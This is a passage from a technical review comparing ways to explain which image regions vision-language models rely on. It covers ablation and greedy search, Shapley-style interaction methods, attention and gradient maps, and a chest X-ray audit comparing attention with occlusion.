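Random masking works only if the important combinations turn up often enough. If an answer needs ten separate patches, only one mask in 1,024 shows them all, so there are very few chances to detect the rise in score. If any one of ten patches can supply the answer, only one mask in 1,024 hides them all. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to averaging over random contexts, and adds that effects in opposite directions can cancel. RISE's large cells make combinations of neighbouring patches more common, because they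 usually hide or show neighbours together, but they also make the map coarser.

A patch's effects under different masks can cancel completely. Suppose the question is "Do the two signs look the same?" and the probability of "Yes" is 0.9. Greying out one sign makes them look different, and the probability drops to 0.1. Greying out both leaves two identical grey squares, so the probability returns to 0.9. Each sign's average effect over the masks is zero, and so is its Shapley value. Single-patch ablation would find both signs, each with an effect of 0.8.

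### Greedy subset search

Greedy search builds a set of patches step by step instead of drawing masks at random. In its simplest form, it starts with the whole image hidden:

1. Reveal each patch on its own and record the score.
2. Keep the patch that gives the highest score.
3. Reveal each remaining patch alongside the ones already kept, and again keep the best.
4. Continue until every patch has a place in the ranking.

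The first step tests 64 patches, the second 63, and so on, so ranking every patch in an 8-by-8 grid takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations. Testing all pairs takes about as many, but this search can build combinations of any size. Faster versions exist, and the search can also stop early. Ranking only the top ten patches takes 595 evaluations.

If sufficiency is the only goal, the search finds one bus sign immediately, because revealing it raises the score by 0.84. The other sign then adds only 0.01 and could rank below the tree. Neither digit adds more than 0.02 at the first step, so the search chooses any patch that adds 0.03 before either digit. The search could also run in reverse, starting with the full image and hiding the patch that lowers the score most. This finds a digit at once, but at the first step hiding either sign alone has almost no effect.

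EAGLE, the search method of Chen and colleagues, combines the two directions by rewarding both sufficiency and necessity. For a one-token answer with probability s, its objective for a set of regions S is

F(S) = s(S) + 1 − s(V without S).

The next table shows how much each objective rises when the search adds the first and second member of each pair.

| Objective | First sign | Second sign | First digit | Second digit |
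|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Necessity only | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With both terms, the search picks the two signs first and second, and it does the same with the two digits. This advantage can make the two-term objective worth the extra computation. Each evaluation scores two images, one with S shown and one with S hidden, so ranking all 64 regions takes about 4,160 forward passes if the software runs each one separately.

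Chen and colleagues cut the image into 64 superpixels, irregular regions of similar colour, rather than a square grid, so region borders tend to follow the edges of objects. They also tested each half of the objective separately on captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The search had an insertion area of 0.698 and a deletion area of 0.525 with sufficiency alone, 0.618 and 0.461 with necessity alone, and 0.701 and 0.460 with both. The combined objective barely improves on the better half in each test, but it does well in both tests. Using 36 regions instead of 64 reduced the search to 666 evaluations, lowered the insertion area to 0.687 and left the deletion area about the same.

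#### Diminishing returns

Greedy search never undoes an early choice. The usual argument that this does little harm assumes that the score is submodular. A submodular score has diminishing returns, so adding a patch to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. If adding a patch also never lowers the score, a classic theorem guarantees that the greedy set scores at least 63% as high as the best set of the same size.

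Neural networks don't have to satisfy either condition. The two signs show diminishing returns, since the second adds less than the first. The digits don't, because the 7 adds 0.02 to an empty set and 0.78 to a set that contains the 4. Adding a patch can also lower the score, as the "Stop closed" notice does. Chen and colleagues found a natural example in which InternVL3.5 recognised a spoon partly covered by a fork only after they removed the head of the fork. They say their objective may not be strictly submodular.

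*Less is More* gives up the guarantee entirely. Its greedy search method, LIMA, ranks regions for models that include CLIP and ImageBind, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a heuristic justified by test results. They looked for steps that changed the model's response by over 0.5 as the search revealed each image. Among the models they compared, those with more parameters or larger-scale pre-training had more of these steps. For ImageBind, sudden drops of that size were more frequent on 1,000 misclassified images than on 1,000 correctly classified ones. They point out that these jumps don't prove that regions interact, since one important region can cause a big jump by itself. Still, the results suggest that greedy search has the least theoretical support on a model's mistakes, which are often what an auditor wants to explain.

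EAGLE's objective can also undervalue patches that matter only together. Suppose there are two signs and the grid splits the number on each. Revealing one digit adds 0.02, because a single digit isn't enough, and hiding it subtracts 0.01, because the other sign is still readable. The digit's total gain is 0.03, so the search would pick a faded timetable with a gain of 0.05 first. Once the search does pick a digit, the other half of that number has a large gain and is picked next. The final ranking may therefore be only slightly wrong, but an experimenter who stops after the first few regions could miss the signs. Larger patches that hold a whole number would avoid the problem.

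LIMA's objective includes a small bonus for regions that differ from those already chosen, which pushes a second identical sign down the list. This helps someone who wants the shortest sufficient explanation, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to list everything that would have to change for the answer to change.

### Sampled Shapley values and interactions

A direct way to estimate Shapley values is to reveal the patches one by one in random orders. Each order of 64 patches needs 63 new passes because all orders share the blank and full images, so 100 orders take 6,302 passes. KernelSHAP, a widely used alternative, scores a sample of masks and fits a weighted sum of patch values to the results. It gives more weight to masks that hide very few or nearly all of the patches.

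A sum of patch values can't represent an interaction, however many masks the experimenter runs. Adding a term for each pair fixes this. The predicted score is then a constant plus a value for every visible patch and every visible pair. For the signs, 0.10 + 0.84 + 0.84 − 0.83 gives the correct 0.95. For the digits, 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.76 gives 0.90. However, the number of terms grows quickly, and each term needs data.

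*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) writes the score as a sum with one term for every possible set of patches. It assumes that only a few terms matter, which avoids testing them all. Each term is added when an even number of its patches are visible and subtracted when the number is odd. Four times the term for a pair equals that pair's interaction averaged over all the ways of masking the other patches.

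SPEX runs the model on batches of specially designed masks. Within a batch, many terms merge into one sum, but if large terms are rare, most sums contain at most one. SPEX then repeats the batch with chosen patches switched between visible and hidden. This flips the sign of the large term in a pattern that depends on which patches belong to it. An error-correcting decoder, like those used for digital messages, uses the pattern to identify those patches, even when the scores are somewhat noisy.

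Kang and colleagues tried this on LLaVA-NeXT, a VLM, with one picture of a dog playing with a basketball. They divided the picture into a 6-by-8 grid, blurred the masked cells, and tracked the log-probability of the model's original answer, "A dog playing with a basketball." Patches of the dog and patches of the ball had positive interactions, so together they supported the answer more than the sum of their separate contributions. Different parts of the dog had negative interactions, which means they were partly redundant. A map of Shapley values for the same picture highlighted the dog and the ball but showed neither relationship.

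The better evidence for SPEX comes from text. On film reviews of 32 to 63 words, its terms accounted for 93% of the variation in a sentiment model's score when words were masked at random. LIME, which fits a weighted sum of single words, accounted for 67%. Shapley values did worse than always predicting the average score, which Kang and colleagues explain by noting that these values only have to add up to the right total. *SPEX* also states that the method can fail when the score depends on many interactions. An outside assessment, *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), describes it as easy to transfer between models but notes that its developers tested it on only a handful of datasets.

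SPEX also needs many masks. For 37 to 92 patches, its published settings use between 1,728 and 27,648, depending on how many large terms the experimenter expects. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it also assumes that a large interaction among several patches usually comes with large terms for smaller groups of the same patches. It runs the model on random masks, trains small decision trees to predict the score from the mask, and extracts the interactions from the trees. Its published tests used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for n inputs, which would be 768 to 3,072 masks for 64 patches.

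Butler and colleagues checked the second assumption on 20 examples each of film reviews and image captions, and it held well in both tasks. When they removed one member from a group on their list of the largest terms, the smaller group was also on the list more than 80% of the time. The bus signs and the digits both fit this pattern. The question of whether two signs look the same doesn't, because the pair has a large term but neither sign has one alone, so decision trees could easily miss the pair's term. The caption test used CLIP, which doesn't write text, so it is weak evidence about a VLM's written answers.

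*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik et al., 2025) also covers models like CLIP. Its method, FIxLIP, fits a value for each input and each pair of inputs, including pairs of an image patch and a word. A picture of 196 patches with a caption of 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs. FIxLIP can reduce this number by keeping only the 72 inputs with the largest individual values, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or by keeping only the 5,880 pairs that join a patch to a word. Selecting inputs by their individual values risks discarding those that matter only in combination.

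FIxLIP lets the experimenter choose the probability p that each patch stays visible. A high p keeps the masked images closer to normal photographs but makes redundancy harder to detect. With p = 0.5, a quarter of the masks hide both bus signs, and each sign gets a value of 0.425. With p = 0.9, only one mask in a hundred hides both, and each sign's value falls to 0.093.

CLIP-type models encode images and texts separately, so 100 masked images and 100 masked captions need only 200 encodings to produce 10,000 similarity scores. A VLM like LLaVA-1.5 processes the image and question together, so each combination of masked image and masked text needs its own forward pass.

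### Optimising one mask with gradients

All of these methods treat the model as a black box. An experimenter who has the weights can use gradients to adjust every part of a mask at once. Xing and colleagues adapted an earlier method called iGOS++ to do this for VLMs. Their mask M has a value between 0 and 1 at each location, where 1 keeps the original image I and 0 replaces it with the blurred version Ĩ. The masked picture is

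Φ(M) = M × I + (1 − M) × Ĩ,

and the software looks for the mask that minimises

f(Φ(M)) − f(Φ(1 − M)) + g(M),

where f is the log-probability of the answer tokens that depend on the image.

The first term is small when blurring the marked region destroys the answer. The second is large when that region alone, with everything else blurred, restores it. EAGLE combines necessity and sufficiency in the same way, but here the mask can change everywhere in a single step. The penalty g(M) keeps the marked region small and smooth, so that the software can't succeed by blurring the whole image. At each step the software scores the two masked pictures, computes how a slight change to each part of the mask would affect f, and moves the mask in the direction that lowers the total.

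This kind of optimisation can settle on a mask that no small change improves, even though a very different mask would be better. To make that less likely, Xing and colleagues added another penalty that simplifies the problem at the start and then fades. The original iGOS++ uses two masks, one for removing evidence and one for restoring it, and multiplies them to make the map. Xing and colleagues replaced them with a single mask, which cut the average time per sample from 19.1 to 7.4 seconds. Two masks scored slightly better in five of six comparisons. On MMStar, for example, the deletion area was 0.279 with two masks and 0.292 with one. The difference is small, so one mask seems the sensible choice.

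Chen and colleagues ran the single-mask method and EAGLE on the same models. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE took about seven times as long (221 seconds against 31 on MMVP, and 436 against 63 on captions). It needed less memory, about 18 gigabytes against 97 on captions, because it doesn't store the intermediate results needed to compute gradients.

The mask method requires every step from pixels to answer to be differentiable. Some VLMs crop a large image into pieces with ordinary image-processing code that gradients can't pass through, and Xing and colleagues had to rewrite that code. A partly blurred region is also hard to interpret, because the model may still be able to read a sign blurred at half strength. The finished map shows which regions matter but not how they relate. If it highlights both bus signs, the experimenter still has to hide them separately and then together to learn that either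 one is enough.

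## The case for cheaper maps from attention and gradients

Every ablation method, from the single grey square to the optimised mask, has to run the model on altered images. Internal read-outs instead use values the model computes from the original image. The forward pass produces attention weights and activations, and one backward pass adds gradients. The main read-outs differ in which of these values they use and how they combine them.

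### Maps from attention weights

Each layer of the language model contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Within a head, every position has a query vector q, and every token it can draw on has a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight that position t gives to token i is

a(t, i) = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d),

where d is the number of entries in each key vector and the sum runs over all the tokens available to t. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is the sum of the value vectors multiplied by their weights. To make a raw attention map for the first answer token, the experimenter takes the final position as t, keeps the weights on the visual tokens and lays them out on the patch grid. This needs one forward pass. Fast attention software usually discards the weights, so the experimenter may have to switch to a slower version that keeps them.

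It is less obvious which head to read. LLaVA-NeXT-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so one run gives 1,024 maps for every answer token, and they look very different. In examples from *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the first layer spreads its weight almost evenly over the image, layers 6 to 11 put little weight on the image, and layers 16 to 26 concentrate on small regions that contain the answer.

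Many heads also have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of weight but contribute little to the output. The formula makes the weights add up to 1, so a head must assign all of its weight even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head puts 0.15 of its weight on a patch of pavement, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.05 on the bus sign, whose value vector has length 1. The pavement is then three times as bright as the sign on the map, but it contributes only 0.015 to the head's output, compared with 0.05 for the sign. The register tokens in Neo and colleagues' experiment may be attention sinks, since replacing them had little effect on the answers.

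Defenders of attention maps answer that experimenters should read only the heads or layers that locate objects. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, select heads using a task in which the model gives the coordinates of a box around a described object. Each head's score is the attention weight it puts on the visual tokens inside the correct box, averaged over the output tokens and then over the examples. To check the selection, they switched off the 20 highest-scoring heads, about 2% of the total. Across eleven VLMs, accuracy on the task fell by up to 80 percentage points, while switching off 20 random heads had little effect. Reading the weights from the output tokens identified more important heads than reading them from the words of the question. Five to ten labelled examples gave nearly the same selection as 200.

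The same heads also affected accuracy on questions about counting, attributes and spatial relations, which suggests that selecting them is useful for more than drawing boxes. The map may still not be faithful for every question, since a head can be important on average but irrelevant to a particular answer.

Other corrections need less computation. Liu, Chen and colleagues replace any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average. They attribute these spikes to patches that share textures or edges with the real evidence, rather than to sinks, but the filter works the same either way. It would also erase real evidence that fits into one patch, as a small bus sign might. Another option is to run the model a second time with a neutral instruction, such as "Describe the picture", and divide the first map by the second. A sink attracts weight under both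 instructions, so it should mostly cancel out.

#### Attention rollout

A raw map also ignores indirect routes. The token for the number 47 in the question may collect information from the sign in one layer, and the final position may then collect it from that token in a later one. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to follow such routes by multiplying the layers together. For each layer ℓ, the experimenter averages the attention matrices of all the heads to get A_ℓ, and adds the identity matrix I because each position also carries its own vector forward:

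Ã_ℓ = ½(A_ℓ + I), and R = Ã_L × … × Ã_2 × Ã_1.

The row of R for the final position gives the map. Ignoring the factors of ½, if the question token puts 0.2 of its attention on the sign and the final position puts 0.5 of its attention on that token, this route adds 0.1 to the sign's total. Rollout needs one forward pass, like raw attention, but it requires the weights from every layer. It also treats all heads as equally important and ignores the value vectors, so it propagates attention sinks like any other attention.

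### Maps from gradients

A gradient measures how fast the answer score s would change if one number inside the network changed slightly. One backward pass computes all the gradients and takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Because gradients are computed for a particular score, they can distinguish evidence for "Yes" from evidence for "No".

Grad-CAM is the best-known method of this type. Its inventors designed it for image classifiers, in which each layer holds many channels and each channel has an activation at every location. If A_k(i) is the activation of channel k at location i, and there are N locations, then

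w_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∂s/∂A_k(i), and map(i) = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k(i)).

The weight w_k is large if strengthening channel k anywhere in the image would raise the score. ReLU sets negative values to zero. In a VLM, the locations can be the visual tokens at a chosen layer, and the channels can be the entries of their vectors. The last layer won't work because its outputs at the visual tokens don't affect the answer, so their gradients are all zero.

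Transformers offer a more natural choice, which is to multiply attention weights by their own gradients. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) does this for questions about charts. Its map adds up

a(t, i) × ReLU(∂s/∂a(t, i))

over all heads in a chosen range of layers. A sink gets a low value if extra weight on it wouldn't raise the score. The researchers also tried multiplying layers together as rollout does, but preferred the sum because it "captured more interesting artifacts". That is a judgement about how the maps look, so it doesn't show that the sum is more faithful.

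The relevancy method that Chefer, Gur and Wolf published in 2021 combines attention gradients with rollout's indirect routes. It starts with R equal to the identity matrix and goes through the layers in order. At each one it updates

R ← R + Ā R, where Ā is the average over heads of ReLU(A × ∂s/∂A),

with the multiplication inside the brackets done entry by entry. A head that has no influence on the score gets a gradient near zero and adds almost nothing, so the method selects heads separately for each answer. It needs one forward and one backward pass.

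#### Evidence for and against

Raw attention doesn't show whether a region supports the answer or counts against it. In the photograph with the "Stop closed" notice, a head that reads text would probably put weight on both the sign and the notice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how often maps mislead in this way in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. For each example, they removed the part of the input with the largest map value and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the map implied. If the value was positive, confidence should fall.

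On VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about photographs, raw attention failed in 40% of cases. Multiplying attention by its gradient reduced this to 6%. Using only the sign of the gradient gave 27%, and only its size 25%, so both contribute. The test counts even a tiny change in the wrong direction as a full failure, so the 40% may overstate the problem. Raw attention often did well on the same researchers' removal tests, so a good score on those tests doesn't rule out errors of this kind.

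The 6% may be optimistic for current VLMs. The models tested were older and chose from 3,130 fixed answers, and nearly every method failed more often on models with more layers. Grad-CAM and the relevancy method also avoid the problem partly by deleting negative values. Their maps would show the bus sign but leave the notice blank, so a reader wouldn't learn that the model had seen evidence for "No".

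#### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients can be close to zero even at a region that strongly affects the answer. If the score is a probability already close to 1, its gradient is tiny. Using the margin as the score avoids this, as it does in ablation.

Redundant evidence causes a similar problem that no choice of score removes. In the photograph with two signs, let x₁ and x₂ be the visibility of each, from 0 for grey to 1 for fully visible, and suppose the score is

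s = 0.10 + 0.84x₁ + 0.84x₂ − 0.83x₁x₂.

This matches the earlier invented scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.10. With both signs fully visible, the gradient for either one is 0.84 − 0.83 = 0.01, the same number that single-patch ablation gives. The gradient map therefore misses the signs for the same reason.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, deals with saturation by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline image x′ to the real image x. For input i it computes

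IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

At α = 0 the picture is the baseline, such as plain grey, and at α = 1 it is the original. The gradient for each sign falls steadily from 0.84 to 0.01 as both signs fade in, so its average is 0.425. For the two digits, the gradient rises from 0.02 to 0.78, so the average is 0.40. These averages equal the Shapley values from before and have the same weakness. Real networks don't respond this smoothly, so the match holds only for this simple score.

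The values add up to s(x) − s(x′), so the experimenter can check the calculation. In practice the software approximates the integral in steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. With 50 steps, this takes roughly as much computation as 150 forward passes, more than twice the 65 that an 8-by-8 occlusion map needs. Integrated gradients gives a value for every pixel or token, but it doesn't save computation the way the other methods here do. It also runs the model on faded pictures, and its results depend on the baseline much as ablation results depend on the fill. A part of the photograph that is already the baseline's shade of grey gets a value of zero, even if the model relied on it.

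### Token activation maps

Token activation maps use neither attention weights nor gradients. The model scores each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a stored vector for that token, and the same operation can be applied at the visual tokens. The starting map is h_i · w, where h_i is the last-layer vector at visual token i and w is the stored vector for the answer token. For the answer "47", the map is high where the model's representation of the patch resembles the stored vector for "47".

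Earlier tokens can leave traces in a later token's map, so the method then subtracts a weighted combination of the earlier tokens' maps. A filter removes isolated spikes. The whole process takes a single forward pass.

Such a map is limited because LLaVA-1.5 places the visual tokens before the question, so their vectors can't depend on it. The starting map for "Yes" is therefore the same whether the question is about the number 47 bus or a bicycle. The subtraction step takes the question's words into account, but it can't show which patches the model used to answer. The method works much better for answers that name something visible, such as the objects in a caption, than for yes/no questions.

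### What each map needs

| Read-out | Runs for one answer token | What the experimenter must extract | Shows evidence against the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1 forward | Attention weights at the chosen heads | No |
| Attention rollout | 1 forward | Attention weights in every layer | No |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | Activations and gradients at one layer | No, because of ReLU |
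| Gradient-weighted relevancy | 1 forward, 1 backward | Attention weights and their gradients in every layer | No, because of ReLU |
| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward per step | Gradients at the input | Yes |
| Token activation map | 1 forward | Last-layer vectors and the output vocabulary | No |

None of these methods works through an interface that returns only text and log-probabilities. Gradient methods also need enough memory to store the forward pass's intermediate results. The image-processing code doesn't have to be differentiable if the experimenter stops the backward pass at the visual tokens, which avoids the rewriting that Xing and colleagues' mask optimisation required.

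### The argument for read-outs

Supporters of these maps argue first that they need less computation. Making an 8-by-8 occlusion map for each of 10,000 images takes 650,000 forward passes, while raw attention maps need only the 10,000 passes that already produce the model's answers. A researcher studying how a model's use of images changes across a benchmark can therefore compute attention maps for every question, but would probably use ablation on only a sample.

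Long answers strengthen the case for attention, because the model computes new weights for every token it writes. A 200-token report on an X-ray comes with 200 maps, so a reader can check the words "enlarged heart" separately from the rest. Gradient methods lose their advantage because they need a separate backward pass for each token's map. Ablation still needs only 65 passes, because rescoring a fixed answer under each mask gives the effect on all 200 tokens at once, although each pass is longer.

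Supporters also value that every read-out in the table except integrated gradients keeps the image intact. An attention map comes from the run that produced the answer, whereas an occlusion map comes from 64 other runs on copies of the image with grey squares in them.

Proponents of these maps respond to the objection that attention is only a correlation by treating the map as a hypothesis and testing it once. The experimenter hides the highest-ranked patches together, then hides the same number of random patches as a control. Including the original run, the test takes three forward passes. It can also catch something that single-patch ablation misses. If the map highlights both bus signs, hiding the highlighted patches removes both, and the score falls by 0.85 instead of 0.01.

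However, a group test can't show which patches in the group mattered or whether there was evidence outside the group. A map that marks the sign and thirty irrelevant patches passes the test as easily as one that marks only the sign. If two signs support the answer and the map marks only one, hiding that sign doesn't change the answer, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it was irrelevant. Repeating the test with groups of different sizes helps with the first problem and still takes only a few forward passes.

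### Attention on the evidence behind wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that attention falls on the right part of the image. They used questions about text in photographs, receipts and documents, for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence. On about 100 examples, they scored each layer by its AUROC, the probability that a random patch inside the box gets more weight than a random patch outside it. They kept the best 10% of layers and averaged their maps for all later questions. The table compares these averaged maps with simpler choices and with AGLA, an earlier method based on Grad-CAM, on a scale where 50 is chance.

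| Map | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| First half of the layers | 59.4 | 56.5 |
| All layers | 68.5 | 59.5 |
| Second half of the layers | 79.5 | 65.9 |
| AGLA | 77.7 | 68.3 |
| Selected layers | 85.2 | 80.0 |

The choice of layers matters, because an average over badly chosen layers is not much better than chance. The examples used to choose the layers came from the same benchmark collection as the test questions, so the advantage might be smaller on other kinds of image.

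The deeper layers put more weight on the evidence than on the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. To help the model, the researchers used the maps to darken areas with little attention, by up to half, and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight VLMs. The four models that used maps from their own family gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Memory problems prevented the researchers from extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, so they used maps from Qwen2.5-VL for those. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT 7B, is therefore weak evidence about that model's own attention. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points without smoothing the map and by 2.4 without the layer selection.

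These results show that attention can locate useful evidence, but not that this evidence decided the original answer. Agreement with boxes drawn by people measures plausibility. The wrong answers make attention maps harder to defend. One explanation from Liu, Chen and colleagues is that habits learned from text override the picture. In one of their examples, the model connects "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text. If that explanation is right, hiding the evidence would leave the wrong answer in place, and a bright spot on the evidence would be unfaithful. If the model misread the evidence instead, hiding it would change the answer, even though the attention map looks the same in both cases.

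### Removing the patches that a read-out selects

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested attention and gradient maps by removing patches. Each example pairs a picture that contradicts common sense, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with an unfinished sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the". The model ranks "moon" above "sun" when given only the sentence, but adding the picture usually reverses the order. The aim was to find the patches that cause this reversal. The study used more than 430 examples for each of two models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B.

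They identified the 20 heads whose output most favoured the word that matched the picture. In these heads, they selected every visual token whose attention weight exceeded a chosen fraction of the head's maximum. For comparison, they also selected tokens by the size of the gradient of that word's score. They then set the selected tokens to zero at the same time and counted how often the model returned to the common-sense word.

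With the full picture, the common-sense word won in roughly a quarter of the examples in LLaVA-NeXT. Removing the 10–30% of patches with the most attention raised that share markedly, and it levelled off at around 80% as the researchers removed more. Removing patches selected by gradient also raised it substantially, but the effect was smaller and levelled off sooner. Removing equal numbers of random patches changed little. On 20 images with outlines of the unusual object, the selected heads in Gemma3 put 4.41 times as much weight on an object patch as on a background patch, compared with 1.74 times for gradients. In LLaVA-NeXT the ratios were much closer, at 2.05 for the heads and 1.88 for gradients.

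This is good evidence that a map that takes little compute can find a necessary region, and the random control strengthens it. It is weaker evidence that attention beats gradients in general, because the gradient map used only the gradient's size, ignoring its sign and not multiplying by attention, while the attention map used heads chosen for this task. Those heads also may not transfer to ordinary questions. When the researchers cut off the heads' attention to the image, accuracy on a test that asks whether an object is present stayed at 87% for LLaVA-NeXT and 84% for Gemma3, so a map made from those heads would be a poor guide to those answers.

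Ortu and colleagues don't say why they removed patches only in groups. Group removal was enough to answer their question of whether the evidence is in a small part of the image. But 10–30% of an 8-by-8 grid is 6 to 19 cells, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them the model needed.

A simpler method avoids choosing heads. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, combine the attention to each visual token across all heads and layers and project the result onto the image, which gives a map for each answer token without gradients. They designed the method for questions about charts, where a reader might want to check that the model used the right bar or the legend, and they report that a deletion test supports its faithfulness. Liu, Chen and colleagues' results for all layers are a reason for caution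 about combining everything, although those results measure agreement with human boxes, not the effect of deletion. Comparing the method with selected layers on the same charts would show whether combining all layers makes the maps less faithful.

### A model trained to point

Masking attended regions also had a large effect on a model with a component built to find visual evidence. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) describes this system, DLR, which adds a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it writes down a point to check in the image. The grounder takes the model's internal vector for that point, uses attention to collect information from the image, and inserts the result into the model's reasoning as 32 extra vectors. The grounder's attention provides the map used for masking.

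The researchers tested it on V*, a benchmark of questions about fine details in images. DLR answered 83.8% correctly on intact images. Masking the regions with the most grounder attention reduced this to 36.5%, compared with 77.7% for the same number of random regions. Many of the answers therefore depended on the high-attention regions. The test doesn't show that the model needed the grounder to find them, because using a separate object detector to locate the object named in the question, then masking it, might produce a similar drop.

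The result also does not carry over to attention in ordinary VLMs. In the last of three training stages, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the grounder for matching the attention map of another vision-language model whenever the answer was correct. This trained the map to favour regions that the other model attended to. Removing the reward lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on V*, but by 16.2 points on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and by 11.4 points on MMStar. Nobody trains the attention heads of a standard Qwen3-VL to produce a readable map. Someone building a new system could add a grounder and test it in this way, but an auditor who receives a finished model has to work with the attention maps its existing heads produce.

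## Do the cheaper maps find the same regions as ablation?

The most direct test is to make both kinds of map for the same image and question and compare them patch by patch, as Sadanandan and Behzadan did in their chest X-ray audit of July 2026. Most other studies test each map separately, for example by deleting its brightest region and counting how many answers change. Two maps can do equally well on such a test while highlighting different regions, so the audit comes closest to answering the question.

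### Attention and occlusion on chest X-rays

Sadanandan and Behzadan asked five models yes/no questions about findings in X-rays from PadChest, a public collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings. The models were the medical VLM MedGemma-4B, two fine-tuned versions of it, LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Fine-tuning changed only layers 15–19 in one version and all 34 layers in the other.

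Their occlusion maps used a grey fill on a 16-by-16 grid and took 256 passes per case, or about 121,000 for the 474 cases in the MedGemma comparison. For the attention maps, they averaged the weights from the last text token to the image tokens over all heads in layers 10–20. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between the two maps, which is 1 if the patches rank in the same order in both, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

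| Model | Rank correlation | Share of occlusion map inside the box | Share of attention map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, layers 15–19 fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8-by-8 grid) | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

In MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, attention tends to be slightly stronger where covering the image has less effect. For the original MedGemma, the 95% confidence interval for this correlation is −0.121 to −0.075, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. Only LLaVA-RAD has a positive correlation, but it barely uses the image, so its attention correlates with tiny effects that decided few answers.

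Other read-outs did no better. For the original MedGemma, the correlations with the absolute size of the occlusion effects were −0.263 for raw attention, −0.257 for rollout, −0.243 for attention multiplied by its gradient, −0.276 for integrated gradients and −0.059 for Winsor-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM. The choice of fill doesn't seem to explain this either, because Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation with any fill they tried.

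### How much the correlations show

A rank correlation gives every patch equal weight, although most patches of an X-ray probably have almost no effect on the answer. Suppose four of the 256 patches matter and the measured effects of the other 252 are noise. A map that ranks those four first, in the right order, and the rest at random has an expected correlation of only about 0.05. A map could therefore rank the decisive patches first and still have a correlation of −0.1 if it ordered the unimportant ones badly. The audit's correlations are evidence against using attention to rank all the patches in an image, but they don't show whether the brightest spots on the two maps coincide.

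It's also unclear how high the correlation would be for a map that works. The audit includes two classifiers trained on chest X-rays as controls, and their Grad-CAM maps matched radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did on every measure. But Sadanandan and Behzadan don't report the correlation between those maps and occlusion maps of the same classifiers. Even on the outlines, the classifiers' lead over the VLMs is narrow, and the best VLM map had more of its total inside the outlines (21.4%) than one classifier's map did (20.9%). In an insertion test, one classifier's map beat a random order by 0.024, and the largest difference for a VLM was also 0.024.

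The share of each map that falls inside the radiologist's box is a better indication of where the bright spots are. MedGemma's occlusion maps put more of their total in the box than its attention maps did, as a defender of ablation would expect. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern, with 19.8% of its attention in the box and only 3.1% of its occlusion map. One explanation is that Qwen3-VL attends to the finding but answers on some other basis. This fits the earlier result that a larger Qwen3-VL model rarely changed its answer when the whole box around an enlarged heart was hidden. Another is that the evidence spans several patches, so covering one leaves enough of it visible. The 19.8% may also just reflect the size of the box, because Qwen3-VL's attention looked nearly uniform in the audit's example pictures, and a uniform map would put the same share of its total in the box as the box covers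 of the image.

The audit's two ablation methods also disagree with each other. RISE, which averages over random masks, produced a nearly uniform map for MedGemma, and its correlation with the absolute occlusion effects was about 0.01. Using 1,500 masks instead of 320 made no difference, so the number of masks is probably not the reason. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the result to the models barely responding to random masking. Perhaps an X-ray with many large holes is so damaged that hiding one more patch no longer matters. Anyone who took RISE as the standard would conclude that single-patch occlusion had failed too.

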